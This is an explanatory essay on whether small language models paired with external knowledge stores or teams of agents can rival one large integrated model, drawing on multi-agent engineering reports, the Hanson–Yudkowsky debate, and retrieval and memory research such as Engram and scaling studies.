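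The agent must also recognise when to search and what to search for. Karpathy imagines a small model that "knows that it doesn't know", but Tang and colleagues found that models judge the limits of their knowledge poorly. An agent that decides to search still needs some idea of what might matter. To look up whether two medicines interact, it must first suspect that they could, often because it knows of similar cases. A search can also fail even when the store holds the answer.

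Finally, the records must stay correct as agents add to them. A shared store can spread mistakes to every agent as well as corrections. The store in the example answers 100 queries a second, so a false record that appeared in 1% of the replies would reach an agent every second, or 3,600 times an hour. Gao and colleagues warn that errors compound when agents build new records on unchecked ones.

An agent must meet all of these requirements to get a fact, so small failure rates compound. Suppose an agent recognises a gap in its knowledge 90% of the time, its search then finds the right record 90% of the time, and 99% of the records are correct. If the failures are independent, the agent gets the fact it needs about 80% of the time. A task that required ten such facts would succeed only about 11% of the time, unless the agent could notice its failures and try again.

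## The case for one large integrated model

A model with all ten facts in its weights could use them without having to detect a gap in its knowledge, run a search or rely on a record. It might recall some facts incorrectly, but it wouldn't lose information in transfers between separate parts. People who favour integration think this matters even more for reasoning than for recall. They expect the most capable systems to keep general knowledge and reasoning together in one large model that works through each task in one continuous context.

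### Decisions that nobody writes down

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) argues against multi-agent systems, drawing on experience at Cognition, which Yan co-founded and which sells a programming agent called Devin. In the essay's example, a lead agent divides the work of copying Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two.

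Sending both subagents the original request might not help. The lead agent may have talked to the user several times and called tools before it divided the work, and any detail could change what a subtask means. Yan therefore recommends sharing an agent's full record of messages and actions. But subagents that start from the same record still can't see each other's choices while they work in parallel, so the bird and the background may have different visual styles. Each action involves unstated decisions, which can conflict even if both subagents follow their instructions.

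A single agent that does the steps in order has its earlier choices in its context when it makes the next one. A large group can't get the same benefit by sharing everything. The 1,000 agents in the example write a total of 50,000 tokens a second, so an agent that read all of it would fill a 128,000-token window in less than three seconds. A single agent can also fill its window, but more slowly. Yan suggests having a second model condense the history when that happens, and admits that this is hard to get right. A summary, like a message between agents, can drop an important detail.

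Ten months later, Yan partly revised this view in *Multi-Agents* (2026). He reports that Cognition now runs systems with several agents, and that they work best when only one agent makes changes and the others contribute information or advice. Systems in which agents write in parallel still see little use, and Yan calls free negotiation among large numbers of agents "mostly a distraction".

One of Cognition's results counts against a single continuous context. A second agent reviews the code Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer does best when it has seen none of the coding agent's context. Yan thinks this is partly because models reason worse after hours of accumulated files and failed attempts, and partly because a reviewer without the user's instructions questions things the coding agent took for granted. The coding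 agent then uses its fuller context to decide which findings to act on. Singer and Garzino Demo had called a model a poor critic of its own answers, and a fresh context seems to make it a better one. But these are Cognition's figures about its own product, and they can't include bugs both agents missed.

### What a small model might lose

Goedecke's objection to the cognitive core is that the concrete examples from which a model learns a technique may be "load-bearing". For example, someone who has learned how thermostats, bank runs and howling microphones work may recognise a feedback loop in an unfamiliar machine. A model stripped of those cases might still be able to define a feedback loop but no longer recognise one. An external store could supply the cases, but only if something prompted the model to retrieve them.

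Goedecke also worries that broad abstractions need many parameters, based on Anthropic's comparison of a large and a small model. The comparison makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how many parameters an abstraction needs or whether better training could fit more abstractions into a small model.

Goedecke also concedes that a model with half the parameters can be 90% as smart, by his rough estimate, if its developers do the job well. But the losses compound with each halving. Going from a trillion parameters to 3 billion takes a little over eight halvings, which would leave a model about 41% as smart (0.9 multiplied by itself that many times). "Smart" has no agreed unit, so the 41% figure only illustrates how a model that looks nearly as good as the next size up can be far behind the largest.

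People may not choose a small model even when it is good. Some once expected a model as capable as GPT-3.5 to be transformative if it could run on a phone. By the time Goedecke wrote, small models had passed that level but remained mostly toys, because larger ones had also improved and gave much better results. Yan saw a similar preference in 2026, when the most popular models shifted from mid-sized to large. This shows that extra capability is worth paying for in many uses, but not that small models have reached a limit. Yan also expects the largest models to become too expensive for most everyday tasks.

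### Training every part together

In training, a program computes a single number *L*, the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions were. It then adjusts every weight *w* by the rule

*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

The derivative ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight *w*, and η sets the size of each training step. Training adjusts all the layers to reduce the same loss, so early layers learn to produce whatever later layers can use, including patterns no word describes.

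When two models exchange text, gradients normally can't pass through the message, because the sender chooses each token from a list. A tiny change to the sender's weights usually either leaves a token the same or replaces it with a different one. Developers can still reward both models when the team succeeds, but one score for a long exchange gives little information about which message helped.

Cognition ran into this difficulty with a design it calls the "smart friend". A small, fast model called SWE-1.5 did the work and could consult a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when a problem seemed hard. Yan reports that SWE-1.5 was too weak for the design to work well, because it was bad at judging when and what to ask. Its successor did better but still fell short of what Cognition wanted. A small model with a store of documents has to make much the same judgements, so it may have the same problem.

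Two strong models, Claude and GPT, did work well together, with the largest gains on the trickiest problems. Yan thinks the small model's failure is a training problem, and Cognition plans to train future models for such exchanges. If that succeeds, developers could get some of the benefit of joint training by training separate agents to work as a team.

### Divisions of labour that did not last

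In 2024, many large models could work out what to change in code but often made formatting errors when they wrote the edit in a form a program could apply. Developers therefore had the large model describe the change in words and a small model rewrite the file. Yan recalls that the small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description and made the wrong edit. By 2025, developers more often had a single model decide on the change and make it in one action.

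Dividing the work had compensated for a weakness of the large model. Once that weakness was gone, the handover only introduced errors. People who favour integration expect the same to happen to many of today's elaborate agent systems, which is a fair warning to anyone designing a team of agents around the weaknesses of current models.

However, better models have also made some teams of agents more practical. Yan says they understand their own context limits better and are better at summarising what a collaborator needs. Devin can now act as a manager that divides a large task among other Devins. Making this coherent took a lot of work, because managers gave overly detailed orders about code they hadn't read and assumed that their subordinates could see what they saw. Better single models therefore remove the need for divisions of labour that made up for a missing skill, but they may help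 those that exist for other reasons, such as a full context window or the need for a fresh look.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on trading thoughts

People disagreed about whether AI systems can share what they learn before language models existed. Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in December 2008. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* predicts that an AI able to do AI research would improve itself extremely fast. Its sequel, *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, explains why he expected this to happen inside one system rather than across an economy of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills.

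One argument for a single integrated model was that any human ability depends on many specialised parts of the brain passing information to one another. An AI that could do biology research the way people do would need most of that machinery, and could then learn many other jobs. Yudkowsky compared a system with only one such ability to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

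Yudkowsky also thought that AIs would find it hard to trade "cognitive content", meaning what a system has learned rather than the raw data it learned from. A chess programmer in 2008 could get a database of games but not a ready-made understanding of them. If two AIs with the same source code each form their own concept of an apple and build further ideas on it, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. If their designs also differ, sharing is much harder. He made an exception for similar AIs deliberately built to share, but otherwise expected each system to do its own learning, especially as computing got cheaper.

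Hanson replied three days later in *Shared AI Wins*. He argued that new technologies start with many different designs and then converge, as cars did after the early steam-powered models. In his view, AI researchers built incompatible systems because they cared more about writing papers than making products. He expected commercial developers to share standards, and groups that accumulated improvements together to beat loners who started from scratch. He pointed to Cyc, a project that was encoding common-sense knowledge by hand for other systems to use. He called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, because complex systems such as cells and economies need a lot of good content as well as good structure.

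Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson answered that babies are born with a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then direct the babies' attention and tell them things. An AI would likewise have to inherit large parts of what humanity had already worked out.

### What language models have borne out

Hanson was wrong to predict that AIs able to use Cyc would arrive well before AIs able to use random human writing, a prediction Zack M. Davis recalls in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). Language models learned from ordinary text, without Cyc. They also support much of the toaster argument, since one general training process produces models that can translate, write programs and discuss biology. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives Yudkowsky credit on this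 point in the same discussion. But he adds that AI projects have become billion-dollar undertakings, which fits badly with Yudkowsky's idea that a small group could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else.

Hanson was largely right that an AI would need content inherited from humans, but wrong about the form it would take. The models inherited it through the text that made them capable. He was also right about convergence, as most leading models now use variants of one architecture, the transformer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, says he was right about sharing too. It notes that developers reuse one network's learned representations in another and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights.

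Several commenters on the review disagreed. Developers still trained most large models from scratch, and averaging generally requires networks that share a starting point and the early part of their training. One commenter doubted that a model could easily pass a fact it had learned to another model, except by training the second on the first one's output. Such training is still a kind of sharing, and models can also exchange information in English. Training on human text gave them this common language for facts as a by-product, although Yudkowsky had thought that even this would take an immense amount of work.

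More recent work goes beyond text. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method in which an agent passes its whole key-value cache to another agent with the same model, which carries on as if it had done the earlier computation itself. This doesn't quite refute the apple example, because Yudkowsky's two AIs had learned separately, while these agents share one set of trained weights. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that different models generally need a learned translation between their caches. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) built small adapters for this purpose, one of them only 13 megabytes. In early experiments with models that had different contexts, their method improved exact-match accuracy by 23% and was 8.5 times as fast as communication in text.

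It is not yet clear how much agents gain by avoiding text. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which internal channels matched text but never beat it, and an audit which found that agents can appear to communicate through such a channel while it carries little information. One possible reason internal channels did not beat text is that a cache is computed from text. If a sender passes on every token in its context, an identical model can rebuild the cache itself. The serious loss comes when the sender leaves something out, which is the problem Yan describes.

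### Search engines and thousands of chips

The most capable models already call search engines, and companies train and serve them on thousands of chips. If that is enough to make them distributed systems with external knowledge stores, the case for one large integrated model seems to fail by definition.

A model split across many chips performs the same computation as it would on one enormous chip. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), the hidden states that cross the links between chips are the same ones that pass between adjacent layers of any transformer, and they don't have to be put into words. Training also adjusts the weights on all the chips to reduce one loss. Integration in this sense doesn't depend on where the weights are.

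No set of weights contains this morning's news or a company's private files, so a model has to search for some of the facts it uses. But when a search engine returns documents, the model still does most of the thinking. It has to decide what to look for, judge the results and combine them with everything else in its context. Agents that only read and report can play a similar role to search. Yan gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which in June 2025 used subagents mostly to answer questions and left the main agent to write the code. The material the subagents read stayed out of the main agent's context.

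A narrower version of the case is still defensible. One jointly trained model, large enough to hold the abstractions a task requires, makes all the decisions that have to fit together, in one context as far as its window allows. It can look up facts, send out searches and get a fresh review of its work.

The example with 1,000 agents fits this version only if the agents gather material for a large model that decides how to use it. If the agents divide the decisions among themselves, they are an alternative to the large model, as is a single 3-billion-parameter model that relies on the store for information it lacks. Agents that exchange whole caches are harder to classify, because copies of one model that share all their internal results are close to being a single model with several inputs.

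This version could still be wrong, because a team of small agents with a good store might match a large model that used the same amount of computation, even on work whose parts depend closely on one another. A thousand independent searches would be a poor test, because both sides already expect small agents to do those well.

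## Can factual knowledge be separated from the ability to reason?

Researchers were connecting language models to external stores of text years before Karpathy described a cognitive core. In 2020, kNN-LM adjusted a model's next-token probabilities by looking up similar passages in its training text, and REALM trained a model together with the search component that supplied its passages. RETRO (2022) matched larger models by drawing on a store of trillions of tokens, and Atlas (2022) let developers update the store without retraining the model. In 2024, Shao and colleagues built a store of 1.4 trillion tokens and, according to *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, showed that retrieval can raise the best performance achievable with a given amount of computation. This work established that stores are useful, but it left open whether a model can do without its own copy of the facts, because these systems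 did not single out facts and keep them out of the model's weights.

### Training a model not to memorise

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to separate factual knowledge from the ability to reason in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Their large memory language models, also known as limited memory language models, keep general knowledge in the weights and look up specific facts in a database. For example, a sentence might say that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio to Letizia Bonaparte. The general knowledge that people have mothers and birthplaces stays in the weights, while the date, the town and the mother's name go into the database because they are specific to Napoleon.

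Each database entry links an entity and a relation to a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August 1769. To find these facts, the researchers had GPT-4o mark them in 1,000 documents, filtered out poor examples and trained a smaller model on the rest. That model processed about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and produced 54.6 million entries. Before each fact in the text, it also inserted a lookup request followed by the value from the database.

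In ordinary training, every token contributes to the loss. Here the loss leaves some out:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), summed over every position *t* that is not in *V*

*V* is the set of positions that hold looked-up values. The model receives these values as input, but training never penalises it for failing to predict them. It learns to write the request and use the reply, but gains little from memorising these values. A commenter on *A Technique of Pure Reason* had suggested something very similar.

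While writing text, the finished model can produce a special marker followed by a request. The software looks for the entry whose wording is closest in meaning to the request and adds that entry's value to the context. The model then continues writing. If no entry is close enough, the software returns nothing.

The researchers compared this model with one of the same size trained on the same text in the usual way. One test measured how many facts in generated biographies were correct. In the other, each model filled in a fact missing from a statement, and an answer counted as correct if the right word was among the model's first five guesses.

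| Model | Biographies | Missing facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained with the database, 382 million parameters | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| The same model with the database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% |

With its database, the small model came close to Llama 2, which is 18 times its size. But the small model was trained only on Wikipedia, which suits these tests, while Llama 2 was trained on much broader text. The improvement on missing facts also nearly disappeared under a stricter measure based only on the first token of the answer, on which the two small models scored 34.6% and 34.5%.

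With the database switched off, the model still scored about three-quarters as well as the ordinary one on missing facts. Some of its correct answers may be guesses, since a model can often guess a person's profession from the rest of the sentence, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge stayed in the weights.

Deleting facts worked better. In a test with 200 invented authors, the researchers removed the database entries for 5% of the material. Afterward, the model was statistically indistinguishable from one that had never seen that material, and its other abilities didn't suffer. The strongest competing method, which changes a model's weights to make it forget, did some damage to what the model was supposed to keep.

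The model also did as well as the ordinary one on five tests of language understanding, so keeping many names and dates out of its weights did no visible harm. But models with a few hundred million parameters can't reason much anyway, and Zhao and colleagues leave complex reasoning as an open challenge. The entries also don't cover the sort of knowledge that Goedecke considers necessary for reasoning. An entity, a relation and a value can record the date of a bank run, but they can't capture an understanding of how one bank's collapse spreads to others.

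### What a store is worth to models of different sizes

A developer could also train a model on ordinary text, facts included, and ask how much a store adds. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* reports an experiment of this kind with models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, connected it to stores of different sizes and gave it five retrieved passages with each question. They then fitted this formula to the results:

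*L*(*N*, *D*, *R*) = *P*(*N*, *D*) − *C* · (*N*/10⁹)^−δ · (*D*/10*N*)^−ζ · log(1 + η*R*/10⁹)

*L* is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is the inverse of the average probability that the model gives to each character of that answer. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect. *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *R* the number of tokens in the store. *P*(*N*, *D*) is the perplexity without a store, and everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval.

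*C* sets the size of that gain. If δ is positive, the gain shrinks as models get larger. If ζ is positive, the gain shrinks as models get more training per parameter, measured against a standard of ten tokens per parameter. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in the store adds about the same amount to the gain, and η determines how small a store can be and still help.

For Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, the fitted values are *C* = 0.01321, δ = 0.604, ζ = 0.258 and η = 10⁶. Both brackets equal 1 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens. With a store of 1 billion tokens, the logarithm is about 13.8, so the gain is 0.01321 × 13.8, or 0.18. The table shows the effect of changing one variable at a time.

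| Change | Gain in perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.18 |
| Store of 10 billion tokens | 0.21 |
| Model of 3 billion parameters, with 30 billion training tokens | 0.09 |
| 100 billion training tokens | 0.10 |

The formula is unreliable for very small stores. It implies that a million tokens would bring half the gain of a billion, but the smallest stores in the experiment held tens of millions of tokens. The fitted value of η was also the highest the researchers allowed, so their data can't show where the gain begins.

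Enlarging the store soon stopped helping much. A store with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain, and stores up to 20 times that size added only the remaining 9%. For the 3-billion-parameter agents in the example, one token per parameter would be 3 billion tokens, or about 12 gigabytes of text. This looks encouragingly small, but the stores were random samples of web pages and the search method was simple. A store assembled for a particular job might keep helping at larger sizes.

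The researchers also filled some stores with text from the model's training data. For models with at least 728 million parameters, these stores produced 72% to 92% of the gain that new text did. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026), a critical review of such studies, treats access to new information and renewed access to old information as separate explanations of a gain. Here, renewed access explains most of the gain. Models are evidently trained on a great deal of text that they can't recall accurately, so a store would be useful even if all its contents had been in the training data.

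### Closer to the right answer, but still wrong

By the measure in the formula, small models gain most from a store, as people who want to pair the two would hope. But when the researchers also measured accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, larger models and those with more training gained more.

The two results are compatible because a retrieved passage can also make wrong answers more likely. Suppose a passage raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 4%, and for a wrong answer from 3% to 6%. The right answer is now four times as likely, but the model still picks the wrong one. Now suppose a larger model starts at 20% for the right answer and 25% for the wrong one, and the passage raises only the right answer, to 30%. The larger model switches to the right answer, even though that answer's probability rose by only half.

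On an easy test of school science, the fitted exponents imply that ten times as much training per parameter reduces the perplexity gain from retrieval by about a fifth but triples the reduction in errors. The effect on errors matters more to the dispute because people use a model's answers, not its perplexity. It suggests that a model needs knowledge or skill of its own to turn a relevant passage into a correct answer.

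The experiment doesn't rule out small models, because the amount of training matters as well as the size. Its 3-billion-parameter model was trained on at most 25 tokens per parameter, while the version of Llama 3 that Patel discussed was trained on more than 200. A small model with that much training might use a store considerably better. The experiment included no models with more than 3 billion parameters, so it also can't show whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

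Below about five training tokens per parameter, a store was a poor replacement for more training. Above that level, each stored token could replace several training tokens. Apparently, a model needs enough training to understand text before a store helps it much.

The benefit of a store also depended on the kind of question. With a store, one model's answer to when anyone was last on the moon changed from "200 years ago" to the correct year, 1972. Answers to primary-school arithmetic problems hardly improved, even when the researchers added the correct answer to the search query to help find better passages. The searches mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, and the problems already contained the facts needed to solve them.

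The computation needed for search is another complication. The search relied on an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, larger than any of the models it served. Processing the largest store for the 30-million-parameter model took almost 12 times as much computation as training that model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it took about a quarter as much as training. Many agents could share this computation, but Emadi finds that published comparisons often leave it out, and a "small" model may depend on a larger one in its search engine.

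### A table of facts inside the model

The experiments above put knowledge in a separate store. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) describes Engram, a design from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that puts a table of stored vectors inside the network instead. Engram addresses the computation that ordinary transformers waste on identifying familiar phrases. In one model that earlier researchers had examined, the first layers represented "Diana, Princess of Wales" as just a reference to Wales, the next layers represented it as a title, and only the sixth layer represented it as a particular person. A lookup could identify such a phrase in one step.

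At each position in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. It merges trivial variants such as "Apple" and "apple", but there are still about 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, too many to give each its own row. Engram therefore assigns each sequence to a row using a hash function, a fixed calculation that scrambles its input into a number. Different sequences sometimes get the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each sequence length and joins the 16 resulting rows into one vector.

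This vector depends only on the last few tokens and takes no account of the rest of the text. "Apple" might need a different entry in a recipe than in a report on computers. The model therefore compares the vector with its hidden state *h*, which does reflect the earlier text, and calculates a gate:

α = σ(*h* · *k* / √*d*)

Here *k* is a version of the retrieved vector that the model has learned to use for the comparison, and *d* is the length of the two lists. Both lists are first scaled to a standard size, and σ turns the result of the comparison into a number between 0 and 1. The model multiplies another version of the retrieved vector, *v*, by α, smooths the product slightly over neighbouring positions and adds it to the hidden state. If the entry doesn't fit the context, α is close to 0, so the entry has little effect.

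A table uses parameters that could have gone elsewhere in the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters are inactive for any given token, and Cheng and colleagues tested how to divide these spare parameters between experts and a table. They kept the total size and the computation per token constant. In a model of about 10 billion parameters, the loss was 1.7248 when all the spare parameters went to experts. It fell to 1.7109 when about 80% went to experts and the rest to the table. When the experts' share was about 40%, the loss was close to 1.7248 again, and it rose further at smaller shares.

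The curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point between 75% and 80% at both model sizes tested. So a model benefits from separate storage, but only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues conclude that memory can't replace computation in a model dominated by its table. The improvement at the best point is modest, equivalent to about 1.4% lower perplexity.

Two models with 26.7 billion parameters each were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One had only experts, and the other had fewer experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters.

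| Test | Experts only | Experts and table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1% | 73.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Adding a table of stored phrases to a model improved its reasoning more than its recall of trivia, although one would expect the opposite. Cheng and colleagues explain that the table does work the early layers would otherwise do, which leaves more layers for reasoning. In support, they found that the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without it.

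*NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors a trained model already has for the last few tokens and feeds the result back in at later layers, without adding a table or new knowledge. On six small models, this raised the average over ten tests by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points. Scores on PopQA rose by at most 0.3 points, while some coding and science scores rose by several points. Part of Engram's effect on reasoning may therefore come from making familiar phrases easier to process rather than from storing facts.

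Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in their finished model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the information. It had never run without its table, so the sudden change may explain some of the loss. Adding the table had raised the TriviaQA score by less than two percentage points, but removing it cut the score by 71%. During training, the model seems to have stored facts in the table that it would otherwise have stored elsewhere in its weights.

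This is some of the best evidence that factual storage and the ability to understand a text can occupy different parts of one system. But it isn't evidence for a shared library, because training adjusts the table and the rest of the network together, so another model couldn't use the vectors without translation. People also couldn't correct a fact by editing a row, because a row has no readable content and may serve many unrelated phrases. The table resembles an ordinary store only in that it can sit outside the chip's own memory, since the tokens alone determine which rows the model will use.

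DeepSeek published the code for Engram with the paper. Other developers have adopted related designs. Qu and colleagues give two examples, LongCat-Flash-Lite, which uses learned vectors for tokens or short token sequences, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses hashed sequences and a gate much as Engram does.

### Facts don't get smaller

Better training methods have let small models do things that used to require large ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that this applies to skills but not to facts. A model can learn a method for solving equations and apply it to any number of them. But the year a particular museum opened doesn't follow from anything else, so the model must store it. Storing a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits.

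Researchers have estimated that a language model can store between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 3 billion parameters could hold at most 750 megabytes of facts, even if it stored nothing else.

To measure how much models recall, Li wrote a test of 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The easier ones concern well-known people and places. For the hardest, a model might have to say what a little-known computer scientist works on and name a real paper, system or colleague. Across 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

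For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each token. This makes sense because an expert can store a fact without being needed for most tokens. A model can therefore store many facts and still use little compute per token, as long as there is enough memory for all its weights.

Li then compared models of different ages. According to a claim called the Densing Law, the capability that developers can fit into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that held for facts, test scores for models of the same size should have risen by about 0.013 a month. Among 100 models with known release dates, scores rose by about 0.001 a month, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

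The test's design partly creates the relationship between score and model size. Li compared several reference models and dropped any question that a less capable model got right and a more capable one got wrong. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also makes scores follow capability more closely than they otherwise would. The test also gives only a rough estimate of an individual model's size. A score typical of a 100-billion-parameter model could easily come from one with 35 billion or 300 billion.

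The contrast between skills and facts matters more to the dispute than the exact slope. If skills keep getting more compact and facts don't, facts will take up a growing share of any model that holds both, and the case for moving them to an outside store will get stronger. But this case depends on the parameters for facts and those for skills doing separate jobs. Li's test was designed to contain only isolated facts, so it can't show whether a model without them would reason just as well.

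### When a rule saves memory

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, work out what limited memory does to recall. They distinguish coverage, meaning how many of the facts a model has seen, from compression, meaning how exactly it can store them. Suppose there are *Q* possible questions with *K* possible answers each. A learner sees the answers to *M* of them, has *B* bits in which to store them and can't look anything up. If the answers are random, its error rate *E* satisfies

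*E* ≥ (*M*/*Q*) · δ\*(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*Q*) · (1 − 1/*K*)

The first term is the error on the answers it saw, where δ\*(*r*) is the lowest possible error rate with *r* bits of storage per answer. The second is the error from guessing the answers it never saw. With ten possible answers, storing each one exactly takes log₂10, or about 3.32, bits.

A learner that sees 80 of 100 questions and has 160 bits of memory can store 2 bits per answer. At best, it will get about 19% of those 80 wrong, and guessing the other 20 brings the total error to about 33%. If it instead stored 48 answers exactly and guessed the remaining 52, it would get 47% wrong. Storing all 80 answers imprecisely is therefore the better strategy, which may help explain why models make mistakes about things they have certainly read. Wang and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B invented facts through adapters of different sizes. Errors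 on these facts rose as the number of facts increased, and larger adapters could take more facts before errors rose.

The calculation changes if some answers follow from others. Suppose the 80 answers come from 40 independent facts, each of which settles two questions. Then 160 bits provide 4 bits per fact, which is enough to store every fact exactly, and the only remaining errors are on the 20 unseen questions. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that reasoning can reduce how much a model must store but doesn't remove the memory limit.

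Both sides can use this result. It supports Karpathy's hope that a poor memory will force a model to learn general patterns, because learning the pattern here saves scarce memory. But that saving only matters if the model has to store the facts itself. A model that can look up all 80 answers gains less from learning that half of them follow from the other half. Removing facts from training might therefore remove some of the pressure to learn how facts are related. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it describes the best possible learner and not what training actually produces.

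### Recall that depends on reasoning

Facts and reasoning also interact when a trained model answers a question. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2025 that can answer either directly or after writing out some reasoning. Reasoning helped even though the questions were simple factual ones, most of which need no chain of deductions. In some cases, it nearly doubled the share of questions for which at least one of many attempts was correct.

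Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The content of the reasoning helped more, because the model recalled related facts that made the right answer easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer away and showed the rest to the model with its reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. If the model had invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

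Recall from a model's weights is tied to its other abilities, so developers can't remove it in isolation. An external store avoids part of this difficulty, but knowing related facts may help an agent decide what to search for, just as it helps with recall. A model that has lost those facts could become worse at both.

### What the experiments leave in the weights

In all these experiments, the model that does the reasoning keeps much of its knowledge. Zhao and colleagues left all general knowledge in the weights. The models in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* trained on ordinary web text, and Engram's table mostly handles short familiar phrases. The results support the idea of a cognitive core that looks up details such as birth dates and the names of minor officials, but they are much weaker evidence for one that also no longer stores the examples from which it learned to recognise a feedback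 loop or a bank run.

The claim that reasoning needs facts is hard to judge as a whole. It is probably false of most isolated facts, since Zhao and colleagues tested models that relied on a database for many names and dates but understood language as well as ordinary models. It may well be true of worked examples and of the common knowledge a model uses to recognize which facts are relevant. The larger accuracy gains in better-trained models are consistent with this, although they could also reflect better reading skills.

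A direct test would train two models large enough to reason well, masking worked examples from the loss for one of them, as Zhao and colleagues masked dates. Both models would then get the same knowledge store and the same unfamiliar problems. The training text would be hard to prepare because a date has clear boundaries, whereas it is hard to say where an example ends and the general lesson begins. Zhao and colleagues see no obvious format for this kind of knowledge, and they worry that a model asked to turn it into questions and answers would make some of them up.

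## Can an agent find what it needs in a large store?

A store of 3 billion tokens, the size that *To Memorize or to Retrieve* suggests for a 3-billion-parameter model, would contain 15 million passages of 200 tokens. The agents in the example receive 2,000 tokens per query, so each search has to pick out about ten of those passages.

### How vector search works

A developer first cuts the documents into passages. An embedding model, a neural network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, then turns each passage into a vector. When an agent sends a query, the same model turns it into a vector, and the search program compares that vector with the stored ones. The passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's enter the agent's context window as text.

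Real vectors usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. In a simplified example with two numbers, the first could measure how much a text is about baking and the second how much it is about water. Suppose a baker asks why the dough is rising slowly, and the query's vector is (1, 0). The store holds three documents.

| Document | Vector | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
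| Baking manual: "Chlorine slows yeast" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 |
| Recipe: "Soak the oats in water, then bake" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 |
| Water company notice: "Engineers doubled the disinfectant on 3 March" | (0, 1) | 0 |

The score is cosine similarity, which Drexler proposed for matching tasks with services. All these vectors have length 1, so the score is the sum of the products of their corresponding components. For the recipe, that is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the search returns two documents, the agent gets the manual and the recipe but misses the notice, which would explain what changed.

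### Combinations that one vector can't return

When each document is stored as a single vector, some pairs of documents may never be returned by the same search. For example, if four documents sit on a clock face at 12, 3, 6 and 9, and the query is the hand, a search for the two nearest documents always returns neighbours. It can't return 12 and 6 together, because 3 or 9 is always closer to the hand than one of them. A third dimension would solve this for four documents, though larger collections need more. The four could sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, where every pair shares an edge and so every pair are neighbours.

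Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a minimum. Suppose a store has *n* documents, and some query must be able to return any set of *k* of them. Every document in the set must also outscore every other document by at least 2γ, so that small errors don't change the result. For vectors of length 1, the number of dimensions *d* must then satisfy

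*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of sets of *k* documents that can be chosen from *n*. Each set needs its own query vector, and the required gap in scores forces these vectors to be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them can't overlap. All the balls lie inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* of them.

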